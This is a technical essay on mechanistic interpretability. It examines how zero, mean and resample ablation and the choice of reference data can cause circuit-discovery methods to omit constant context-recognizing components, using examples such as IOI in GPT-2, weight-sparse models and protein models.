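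The search uses attribution patching, so a component that is constant within a task never enters that task's circuit. The comparison of zero and mean ablation therefore covers only components that vary, and the agreement between the two doesn't show that constant signals hardly matter.

The size of the circuits also limits what we can conclude from the agreement. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% of components includes most of the model's 26 MLP layers. Removing the variation from that many layers may reduce accuracy so much that removing their averages as well makes no visible difference. Circuits this large are also almost certain to overlap, as Li and Subramani recognise.

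The components these circuits share are thus ones whose outputs vary within every task. The circuits would all omit a component that has the same output on all six tasks, even though every task shares it. They would also omit a context recognizer with one fixed output on addition prompts and another on IOI prompts, although it might distinguish the tasks better than anything the search found.

Some of the apparent lack of specificity could therefore come from the search, which removes components whose only role is to signal the task. This is an inference, and it probably isn't the main explanation. The neuron-level search has the same limitation and still finds much more specific circuits, so the coarse division into heads and whole MLP layers seems to matter more.

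An experiment with learned features shows how hard it can be to interpret what remains. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani zeroed 256 features that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the IOI examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Zeroing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

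That can't be the full explanation, because the original and altered prompts had the same template and differed only in the names. A feature that encoded only the template would have had the same value on both and scored zero. The 256 features must respond at least partly to the names or their positions, and any features that respond only to the template are outside the circuit.

Researchers can use the random sets to look for such omissions, since the sets consist of components from outside the circuit. In the OLMo-2-1B example, zeroing one of these sets lowered accuracy by about 65 points, so some of those components matter when they are zeroed together. A researcher could ablate the same sets with averages from the task's own prompts, which would preserve any constant signals. If accuracy then stayed near 95%, the loss under zero ablation would have to come from removing those signals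 or from the disturbance that zeroing causes. Size-matched shuffles could help distinguish the two.

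## Choosing reference data in which the context varies

Zero ablation exposes a constant component, but it can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. A less disruptive method is to replace the component's output with a different output that it produces on real text.

Many researchers still match the two prompts as closely as they can. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, changes a fact or a rule in each prompt but keeps the format and length the same, so that any change in the output comes from that edit. The MIB benchmark, which compares methods of finding circuits, supplies one fixed counterfactual for each prompt to keep the evaluation consistent, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Because the information shared by the two prompts in a pair doesn't vary, the benchmark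 gives no credit for finding a component that carries only that information.

### Averages over all the training data

Gao and colleagues, who tested a constant query, took their replacement values from the models' whole pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns to predict the next token.

Their sparsest models, all trained on Python code, have about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In another, it puts a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True".

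To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model as follows:

1. They divided the model into very small components: single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single numbers that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. They gave each component an on–off switch that has the same setting on every prompt and at every token. Switching a component off freezes it at its mean over the pretraining data.
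3. They trained the switches to keep both the loss on the task and the number of active components low.
4. They chose the size at which the circuit's loss was 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%, since e^−0.15 is about 0.86.

At the end they also rescaled and shifted each circuit's logits to improve its calibration. They say it's unclear whether this is principled, and it gives the circuit some help that the original model didn't have.

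The circuits in the sparse models were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string has only 12 components and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the task depends on at least part of the circuit. But this test can't show that the circuit is complete. If the task depends on both a component in the circuit and a constant one outside it, ablating the first will ruin performance whether or not anyone has found the second.

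### The missing variable name

One of the 20 tasks shows what matched pairs leave out. The code creates a variable as either an empty set or an empty string, and the model later has to continue the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Gao and colleagues believe that one of their models does this in two steps:

1. Where the code says "current = set()", an attention head copies the name "current" onto the token "set()".
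2. When "current" appears again, a later head looks for a token that carries this name. It finds "set()" and copies the information that the variable is a set.

Suppose we pair this prompt with one that says `current = ""`, which makes the variable a string. Both prompts name the variable `current`, so replacing the copied name with the one from the other prompt changes nothing. The search therefore keeps the components that carry the variable's type and discards the ones that copy its name.

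Using a different name in every pair doesn't help, because the name is still the same within each pair. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that this kind of patching made it much easier to get good scores but produced unsatisfying circuits. They conclude that using averages over the pretraining data gives much more complete circuits.

If the copying step's output is replaced with its average, the name "current" doesn't reach the right token. The later head then has nothing to match, so the loss rises and the search has to keep the copying step.

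A variant of the task is an even better example, because the variable is called "current" in every prompt. Averages over the task's own prompts, taken at matching tokens, would preserve the name here too. Yet the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this variant includes the components that copy the name, and the two-step account above comes from that circuit.

They don't report a search of the same variant with task averages, so we can't see directly what that search would have missed. The wider range of code is only part of the explanation. Each frozen component is fixed at the same value for every token, so the average mixes the token "set()" with all the tokens around it. Even an average over the task's own prompts would blur the name if it mixed tokens this way.

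The same reference data can be broad for one model and narrow for another. These models were pretrained only on Python, so a signal that the text is Python would be constant throughout their pretraining data. Missing this signal does little harm in a model that handles only Python. For a general model such as Gemma 9B, averages over Python code would leave the "is python" features in place.

### Random values are harder to pass than averages

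If a component doesn't matter, we should be able to give it any value it takes on ordinary text without changing the model's behavior. Causal scrubbing requires this, among other things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing, and in early experiments they found this requirement alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

They argue that relying on averages isn't so bad. An unrealistic average matters only if the circuit depends on the component it replaces, and in that case it should usually hurt the circuit's performance, which would make the circuit look worse than it is.

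*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication that gives some reason to doubt this. The researcher trained similar models on simple English stories and used the same kind of pruning to find circuits. One task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the correct word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 components that gave these new answers more than 95% of the time.

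A search can build a circuit for a task that the model never learned by choosing what to remove. The researcher used zero ablation in this experiment, and using averages over pretraining data instead may make this harder.

The replication also compared zero ablation with replacement by pretraining averages. On the real pronoun task, about 10 components were enough with zero ablation, while the circuits had about 100 with pretraining averages. This is surprising because zero ablation removes every constant signal, so we might expect it to require the larger circuit.

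The rescaling of the residual stream before the output probably explains part of this. Removing components makes the stream smaller, and the rescaling magnifies whatever is left, so a few components can have a large effect. When the researcher fixed the scaling factors at their values in the original model, the circuits became much larger. A small circuit under zero ablation is therefore poor evidence that the model uses few components.

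The researcher also ranked components by how much damage ablating each one did, and found that the circuits contained few of the highest-ranked components. Many of those missing from the circuits were active on most text and had no obvious meaning. The replication suggests that they keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant bias would. If so, even mean ablation with averages taken over pretraining data can miss constants that the model relies on.

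### Small changes to explore, large changes to confirm

The best set of altered prompts depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the five changes to an IOI sentence mentioned earlier. In the original sentence, John and Mary go to the store, and John gives milk to someone the model has to name. For each change, the table lists the three names in order and what the change does.

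| Names in the sentence | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John | (original) | |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Which names occur | Which position repeats; the answer is the second name |
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer, and its position | The two names; one of them repeats |
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer | Its position; the two names; one of them repeats |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether a name repeats | The first two names |
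| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Which names occur, and whether one repeats | The rest of the sentence |

(They describe the change to "Mary, John, Mary" as keeping the same subject, but in their example the subject changes from John to Mary. The table goes by the example.)

Small changes to the prompt make it easier to work out what a component does. Suppose the original prompt contains the names "John, Mary, John", and replacing a head's output does a lot of damage when the new value comes from "John, Mary, Mary" but none when it comes from "Alice, Bob, Alice". The head then probably carries the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. Taking the new value from "Alice, Bob, Bob" would also have done damage, but we couldn't have told whether the new names or the new position caused it.

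Large changes to the prompts suit the final test of a circuit, which should vary everything in the hypothesis. If one set of altered prompts can't cover every way the task could vary, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several.

We could also vary the ending by adding a row for "John and Mary went to the store. John wanted to", where the next word should be a verb. The signal that a name comes next would then vary, along with anything else that depends on the ending.

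With such different prompts, the result depends on which way we move the values. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds when both words are there. Putting values from a prompt of random English words into the original run shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. If we instead start with the random words and restore one original value at a time, only the neuron brings back "Prize".

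A context recognizer often works in the same way. In the earlier example, the model predicts "Traceback" only if the text is Python and the last name is new. Restoring the Python signal in a run on a recipe wouldn't produce "Traceback", because the other condition is still missing, but removing the signal from the Python run would stop the prediction. Ablation therefore works better here, though restoring values works better when either of two components is enough on its own.

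### Ordinary addition as the reference

A researcher can also vary the task and keep the format fixed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* does this with off-by-one addition, where the prompt contains examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that follows the pattern answers 7.

The reference prompts contain the same problems with ordinary answers, "1+1=2" and "2+2=4". The researchers ran Gemma-2 9B on an off-by-one prompt and replaced parts of the computation with values from the matching ordinary prompt. If the model's preference moved from 7 back towards 6, the replaced part had helped add the extra one.

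They found three groups of attention heads this way. One group detects the gap between the expected answer and the one given in the examples. A second group, which the paper calls function induction heads, carries this information to the new problem. A third group, in the last two layers, seems to combine the results.

With 16 examples in the prompt, the model got 86% of off-by-one problems right. After the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads, the model got none right and gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

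If the reference data had been other off-by-one prompts, they would all have followed the "add one" rule, and any part of these heads' outputs that only signals the rule would have stayed in place. Using ordinary addition prompts as the reference data removes that part, so the search can find it.

The same experiment also shows a limit of this reference data. The model still added perfectly after the replacement, so the components that do the addition were working normally. Both kinds of prompt contain sums in the same format and call for a number, so a component that signals that the task is addition would have the same output on both and score zero. The circuit explains where the extra one comes from, which was the paper's main question, but not the whole task. Finding the addition signal would require a different reference, such as subtraction prompts.

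The six heads do more than add one to a sum. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs in four related tasks: adding two to a sum, moving each multiple-choice answer along by one letter, shifting letters in a cipher, and adding in base 8. Accuracy fell substantially on all four, but it didn't reach zero for the multiple-choice questions or the cipher, so other components must contribute to those two tasks. The paper also reports that the original circuit doesn't perfectly meet its tests for faithfulness and completeness.

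### Four ways to hide a repeat in a protein

The choice of altered prompt may matter even when several kinds lead to the same circuit. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds for ESM-3, a model trained on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy and had the model predict it, which it can do by using the other copy.

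They created four versions of the reference data by replacing each amino acid in that other copy with the most similar one, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling their order, or hiding them all. For each version, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits overall, and the other circuits contained most of their components. The circuits may be small because similar amino acids share chemical properties. A component that carries only a shared property would hardly change, so the search would leave it out, just as a search with matched prompts leaves out the variable name.

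But the researchers also tested each circuit with the other kinds of altered sequence. If the small circuit had depended on those chemical signals, it should have done badly once the reference data no longer preserved them. Instead, it remained about as faithful as the larger circuits. This supports Pomerants and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of reference data affects the circuit's size more than its mechanism, and that the similar replacements simply rank the components better.

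They repeated the comparison for single neurons. When they shuffled the segment, they again found 83% of the neurons they had found with similar replacements. For neurons that respond to biological properties, they found 73.5%.

All four alterations leave the rest of the protein unchanged, including the copy with the hidden amino acid. A component that responds only to those parts would give nearly the same output in every case, so all four searches could miss it. Their agreement is good evidence about how the model uses the repeated segment, but it doesn't show what else the model needs.

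### Nested reference sets for IOI

These studies suggest a procedure for finding context recognizers: start with narrow reference data, widen it in steps, and record which components enter the circuit at each step. For IOI, the evaluation data would stay the same throughout, and there would be four reference sets, each including the one before:

1. **Same template.** The original sentence with three unrelated names, as in the ABC prompts.
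2. **Other templates.** ABC prompts from all 15 templates, so that the place, the object and the wording vary.
3. **Other tasks.** Prompts that compare years, complete Python docstrings, or stop where a verb belongs.
4. **General text.** Web pages, books, code and text in other languages.

The table shows when the search could first find each of five components. The first four are hypothetical, and the last is like the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

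| What the component carries | Same template | Other templates | Other tasks | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which name to output | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| That the sentence is about a store | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| That a name comes next | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| That the text is English | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| A fixed value at the first token | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

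Ablation can find a component only if the model uses it and the metric is sensitive to its effect. For the name signal, this requires a metric such as the probability of "Mary" instead of the logit difference.

The new prompts in each set should far outnumber the old ones because, as in the gate example, any prompts that still end before a name would preserve part of the name signal.

A component that enters at the third step was not necessarily constant on the IOI prompts. Its output may vary across them, and the search may have discarded it earlier only because it feeds a constant signal. To tell the two cases apart, we can compare each new component's outputs on the IOI prompts with its outputs on the second reference set.

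Some components may also enter a circuit by chance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. They varied only how common the tokens were in the pretraining data, and ran each search three times. The circuits contained different edges, even between repeated searches on the same kind of tokens. But the edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

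A new component at the third step might therefore be a substitute for one that the search kept at the second. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. We can also apply the cross-test from the protein study by running the circuit from the second step with replacement values from the third. If it works just as well, the new components probably aren't needed. If its performance drops sharply, the circuit was relying on something that the narrower reference data had supplied.

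One practical difficulty is that no token in a Python function corresponds to the second "John", whereas every token in an ABC prompt has a counterpart in the original sentence. We could match the last tokens of the two prompts, since both come just before the prediction. For earlier tokens, the simplest choice is a single average over all positions, like the one Gao and colleagues used.

A single average also removes information about position, so it can expose components that carry nothing else. However, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 2,557 and occurs at only one or two tokens in a text, so its average over 1,000 tokens would be about 3 to 5. Replacing it with that average would be almost as damaging as setting it to zero. This would expose the component in the last row of the table, but the damage would also dominate the results for all other components. A researcher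 could leave the outputs at those few tokens unchanged during the main search and test them separately.

### What wider reference data cost

More varied reference data generally produce larger circuits. When the replacement values come from general text, the circuit for IOI has to include all the components that make the model treat the prompt as an English sentence about people. Many of these would also appear in the circuit for any other English task. A researcher who wants to know how the model chooses between Mary and John has good reason to leave them out, and labelling each component with the step at which it entered the circuit would let readers do so.

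Averaging a component's output over very different texts can also give a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component outputs (1, 0) before a name and (0, 1) before a verb. If both are equally common in the reference data, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which later layers may not be able to use. Replacing the output with this average could hurt the model's performance because the value is unusual, as well as because the name signal is lost.

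Resampling avoids the problem because (0, 1) is a real output. But that output signals to later layers that a verb comes next, and this false information may lower the probability the model gives to "Mary". The result would be more convincing if mean and resample ablation agreed. A size-matched control can also help.

Researchers can only vary what they think of, or what their general text happens to contain, and this limitation is the hardest to avoid. The evaluation data matter here as much as the reference data. Wang and colleagues used what they had learned about IOI to build a harder prompt. Between the trip to the store and the gift of milk, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occur twice. GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence was about John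 instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the additional text alone wasn't the cause.

In the harder prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary". No IOI or ABC prompt has a second "Mary", and Wang and colleagues say this behaviour is beyond their analysis. Taking replacement values from the whole internet wouldn't have revealed the behaviour either if they had still measured the effects only on ordinary IOI prompts.

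The replication of the weight-sparse study found a more serious case. In its version of IOI, the model must predict "him" or "her" to match the first of two people, and the prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit can succeed on these prompts by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many circuits gave it a probability near zero because they used the opposite of the second person's gender.

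*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* instead tries to explain individual weights across the full training distribution, without choosing a task first. This avoids guessing which contexts to vary, but it gives up the small, specific question that made a circuit for IOI manageable.

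## What a claim of completeness covers

A circuit can be accurate about the components it contains and still leave out components that the model needs. The argument that circuits found with narrow reference data are incomplete has three premises:

1. A complete circuit contains every component the model uses for the behaviour.
2. The model uses context recognizers for the behaviour.
3. Mean and resample ablation leave these recognizers out when the reference data come from a single context.

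The premise about ablation follows from the earlier proof whenever a recognizer's output is constant, but we can't infer from it whether a particular published circuit lacks a recognizer. For IOI, the recognizer might be in the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout.

Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises, and depends on what we mean by "the behaviour" and "uses".

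### Which behaviour the circuit explains

Miller and colleagues argue that defining a task requires choosing an ablation as well as a set of prompts. A researcher should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the question is how the model picks the name, given that it will output one. The two circuits would differ and both could be correct, just as the position edge in X-Proportion belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

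The replacement value is one of six choices they list. The others are how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, which tokens to ablate at, whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. "The IOI circuit" therefore has no fixed meaning until the researcher states these choices.

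But the choice of ablation doesn't change what the model normally does. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49% with nothing ablated, and whether a signal that a name comes next contributes to that 49% doesn't depend on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues define the task as predicting the final token of the sentence, so predicting that a name comes next is part of it. A researcher can narrow the task to choosing between two names, but must then narrow the claim of completeness to match.

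Letting the ablation define the task also makes completeness too easy to achieve, because a component that the ablation leaves unchanged could never count as missing. "The circuit contains everything the model uses" would then mean only that it contains everything this ablation can detect, which is much less than most readers would expect.

For the wider task, reference prompts that end where a verb should come next would be more precise than zero ablation, which also removes biases and attention sinks unrelated to names.

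### What it means to use a component

Someone could also argue that the model does not use a constant component in any interesting sense, because the component carries no information about the input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which trains probes to read a model's developing prediction from its middle layers, gives an example. Suppose a probe relies on its input always having a large positive value in some direction. The value hardly varies, so the probe is using it as a bias. Setting it to zero would greatly increase the loss and make the direction look informative, but replacing it with a constant, typical value would increase the loss only slightly. The paper therefore uses mean ablation in its experiments.

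This is a good reason not to call the direction informative. But the probe in the same example relies on the value and would fail without it, so a constant can be necessary without carrying information.

How much information a component carries also depends on the data, even when the model stays the same. For example, the gate g is 1 on task prompts and 0 on other text. Its value carries about 0.011 bits of information per text if one text in 1,000 is a task prompt, 1 bit if half are, and none if all are.

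A massive activation carries almost no information on nearly any text, but a context recognizer carries some when the texts come from more than one context. The argument from information therefore justifies omitting recognizers from an account of what the model does within one context, but not from an account of what it does in general.

### Why researchers might still leave constants out

Nanda argues that leaving constants out lets a researcher isolate one question. It also keeps the circuit readable. Miller and colleagues point out that the whole network is trivially faithful and complete, so these two properties are useful only in a circuit that is also simple.

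One can also argue for describing shared components separately. If a signal that a name comes next contributes to many tasks, one description of that signal could be enough for all of them. Repeating it in each circuit would make the circuits longer and their differences harder to see.

These are good reasons to publish a small circuit. They don't justify calling it complete without saying what the researcher held fixed.

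### Testing every subset of the circuit

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness and also proposed a formal test of completeness, which compares the circuit with the full model after ablating the same components in both.

Let M be the full model, C the circuit and K any subset of C. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the researcher mean-ablates everything outside C. Removing K from the circuit gives F(C∖K), and removing it from the full model gives F(M∖K). The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

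|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every K.

Their example is a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough for the task. The margin is 4 when at least one circuit works and 0 otherwise. C₁ on its own gives a margin of 4, so it is perfectly faithful. If K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, which gives 0, while the full model still has C₂ and gives 4. The score is the difference, 4, which shows that C₁ is missing something.

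A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets, whole groups such as the Name Mover Heads, and subsets found by a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and whole groups gave small scores, but the greedy search found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a separate result.) The high-scoring subsets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

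The IOI circuit is therefore incomplete by this test, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But the missing parts that the test found can't be constant components.

### How a constant component passes the test

Suppose A is a head outside the circuit that outputs c on every IOI and ABC prompt. The test compares two runs:

- In the run of C∖K, A is outside the circuit, so the researcher sets it to its average, c.
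- In the run of M∖K, A works normally and outputs c, unless removing K changes its output.

Both runs receive the same value from A, so leaving A out of the circuit adds nothing to the score. This is true for every K that doesn't disturb A, so checking all 67 million subsets wouldn't reveal the omission.

By the same reasoning, the score of 3.09 shows that at least some omitted heads did not produce their average values in the damaged model. If they all had, the two runs would have been identical and the score would have been zero.

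Removing K can change the output of a constant component. Suppose a head in the circuit outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and A outputs the square of this number, so A's output is always 1. Removing the head by mean ablation sets its output to 0, a value it never normally produces, and A's output drops to 0 in the full model. In the circuit's run, A stays at its stored value of 1. If the margin is 4 times A's output, the score is 4, so the test detects A.

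With resample ablation, the head would still output +1 or −1, A would stay at 1, and the test would miss it. The test works here only because mean ablation uses an unrealistic average, which is normally a weakness.

Backup heads are easier to catch because their output changes when the main heads are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then found eight other heads that had taken over. Four of these resembled the Name Mover Heads even before the removal. The others behaved differently, including two that attended equally to both names and copied them.

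Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the logit of the right name. It did well on faithfulness, with an average logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But it did poorly on completeness, because the full model did much better than the simpler circuit when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads from both.

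Wang and colleagues also require a circuit to be minimal, which means that every head in it must make a difference after some other set of heads is removed. A constant head would normally fail this requirement because ablating it replaces its output c with c. If a researcher identified the name signal and added it to the circuit, the minimality test would be a reason to remove it again.

Using zero ablation throughout the procedure would expose a needed constant component, provided the metric was sensitive to it. Even with K empty, the circuit would run without the component and the model would run with it. This is the ordinary faithfulness comparison, so testing the other subsets wouldn't be necessary to detect the component.

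### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is a stricter test. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues designed it to test a hypothesis about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. According to *Causal scrubbing*, such a hypothesis implies that certain activations can be resampled without changing the model's behaviour. The method resamples those activations and checks whether the behaviour changes.

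*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a mathematical framework for this kind of explanation, describes the procedure formally. In outline:

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of variables and states which parts of the model compute each variable.
2. Starting from the output and working backwards, the researcher replaces every connection outside the circuit with its value on a randomly chosen prompt.
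3. The researcher also replaces every connection inside the circuit, but takes the value from a random prompt on which the hypothesised variable is the same.
4. If the model still behaves as before, the hypothesis passes.

For instance, suppose the hypothesis is that an S-Inhibition Head carries only the position of the first "John". We could then replace its output with its output on a sentence about Alice and Bob in which the repeated name first occurs in the same position. If this changes the answer, the head must carry something else that matters. An ordinary faithfulness test can't check this because it leaves the circuit's own components unchanged. However, causal scrubbing takes a lot of compute. Miller and colleagues note that it treats every path through the model separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

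The stricter test doesn't help with constant components, because resampling still replaces c with c. The hypothesis that A is irrelevant will pass, even if the model can't do the task without A.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish this hypothesis from the correct one. Whether we say that A always carries the same value or that A is irrelevant, the method lets us replace A's output with its output on any prompt, so we run the same experiment for both claims.

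A more varied dataset would tell them apart. In the earlier "Traceback" example, the model predicts an error message only if the text is Python and the last name is new. If half the dataset were Python and half ordinary English, resampling the Python signal would turn it off about half the time on Python prompts. The model would then often fail to predict "Traceback" where it should, so a hypothesis that ignored the signal would fail.

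### Faithfulness can favour the worse circuit

Several studies from 2026 report further problems with faithfulness scores. Some of these problems look like the effect of missing context recognizers but have a different cause.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined whether a higher faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. They made variants of published circuits by swapping some components for others, then used resample ablation to measure how well each circuit reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. For a task about comparing years, they counted valid answers instead. They called a pair *misranked* if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

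| Share of pairs misranked | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published against altered | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| IOI, altered against altered | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years, published against altered | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Comparing years, altered against altered | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

Zero ablation seems better in the first row but is worse in the rows for comparing years. No replacement value was best throughout. The problem also affected circuits found by automated searches. On four tasks in pretrained language models, faithfulness under resample ablation misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

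These figures can't show which method handles constant components best, because the standard of comparison uses resample ablation, under which including a constant component doesn't improve a circuit's score. Suppose one circuit includes a context recognizer and another of the same size includes a component that varies instead. Faithfulness under zero ablation might reasonably rank the first higher, but this ranking would count as an error in the study if the second did better on the new prompts. Some of the 55.6% could have arisen this way, though the study gives no way to estimate how much.

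Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking partly to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components operate under abnormal conditions. To test this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough.

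They suggest that some of these connections may stabilise the circuit rather than carry task information, and that future methods should represent such dependencies. "Context" here means the rest of the network, not the setting of the prompt, so they are not describing context recognizers. Of the 96 corrections, 72 involved mean or resample ablation, which leave a constant signal at its normal value. Restoring such a signal changes nothing, so these 72 corrections must have come from signals that vary. Constant signals could have contributed to the other 24, which involved zero ablation.

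### Missing the model's mistakes

A circuit can also omit components whose effects vary but rarely change the answer. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues compared four IOI circuits with GPT-2 small under mean ablation. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones.

They then searched for omitted heads that would make the original 26-head circuit reproduce more of the errors. They added 63 combinations of head and token position and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads in the same pattern raised the share to between 17.3% and 41.3%.

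The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object, for example "bone", with information from "snack", 107 of the 137 answers became correct. In other cases, early heads changed how the model represented the right name, which made later heads less likely to retrieve it.

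These heads vary with objects and names, so they aren't constant components. The original search probably missed them because the model chooses the wrong name on fewer than 1% of prompts, and such rare cases barely affect the average logit difference.

Comparing errors wouldn't expose a name signal either, because Zhang and colleagues scored only the two names in each sentence. The model's only possible error was therefore to choose the wrong name, such as "John", rather than a word like "the".

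### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits for IOI, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of those that appear in at least one of the circuits. Each circuit produced the right name on every prompt with the rest of GPT-2 set to zero.

They call a circuit complete if the model performs near chance without it. Removing either of these two circuits left accuracy at about 46%. That shows that the remaining edges can't do the task alone, which is much weaker than showing that the circuit contains everything the model uses. It's also a little puzzling that the model fails without the first circuit, since 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges are still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are very important, or edges outside the second circuit interfere with what is left of it.

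Chen and colleagues also found that three edges alone gave the right name 86.7% of the time. These edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as working against the right answer, because it lowers the logits of names it attends to.

The three-edge circuit probably works by counting names. Without any inputs to its queries and keys, the head should attend about equally to every token so far. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more than "Mary" and leave "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer very differently from the normal model, in which this head pushes towards the wrong answer.

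Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop describing a circuit as *the* mechanism for a task. Their result means that a compact circuit with perfect accuracy may be incomplete, containing only a small share of what the model uses.

It doesn't show that the model can work without context recognizers. Zero ablation removes their signals, but a circuit can score 100% on this measure even if it gives both names a tiny probability.

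A comparison using the KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary, is more relevant. With the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of about 353 edges under resample ablation and 2,195 under zero ablation. Some of the extra edges may carry constant signals, while others may have been kept only because zeroing them disturbs the model. We can't tell from the totals how many there are of each kind.

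### When a circuit works on another version of the task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of a task and checked whether a circuit for one version was faithful on another. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit was faithful on the other. In 86 pairs this was true in only one direction, and in seven it was true in neither. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

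The replacement values came from counterfactual prompts for the version under test. A recognizer outside the circuit that has the same value on both prompts in a pair would therefore have had the right value for the new version, so the lack of such a recognizer can't explain why these circuits failed. The failures must involve components that vary within the pairs. For the same reason, the 43 successes don't show that the circuits can recognize both versions.

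The paper also searched for one circuit using a mix of prompts from two tasks. When the tasks were arithmetic and identifying which object is in which box, the combined circuit in Llama-3.1-8B had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Each single-task circuit did badly on the other task, with the arithmetic circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scoring 0.12 on arithmetic.

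Combining tasks in one dataset is a poor way to find task recognizers if each prompt's counterfactual comes from the same task as the prompt. Every replacement would then preserve the signal for that task, so the combined circuit could contain the components that perform both tasks but none that select which one to perform. Pairing an arithmetic prompt with a counterfactual about boxes would be more likely to reveal the components that make that selection.

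### Explaining how a behaviour works but not when it starts

A missing context recognizer matters most when someone uses a circuit to predict what a model will do in a new situation. Wang and colleagues give such prediction as one reason to study mechanisms.

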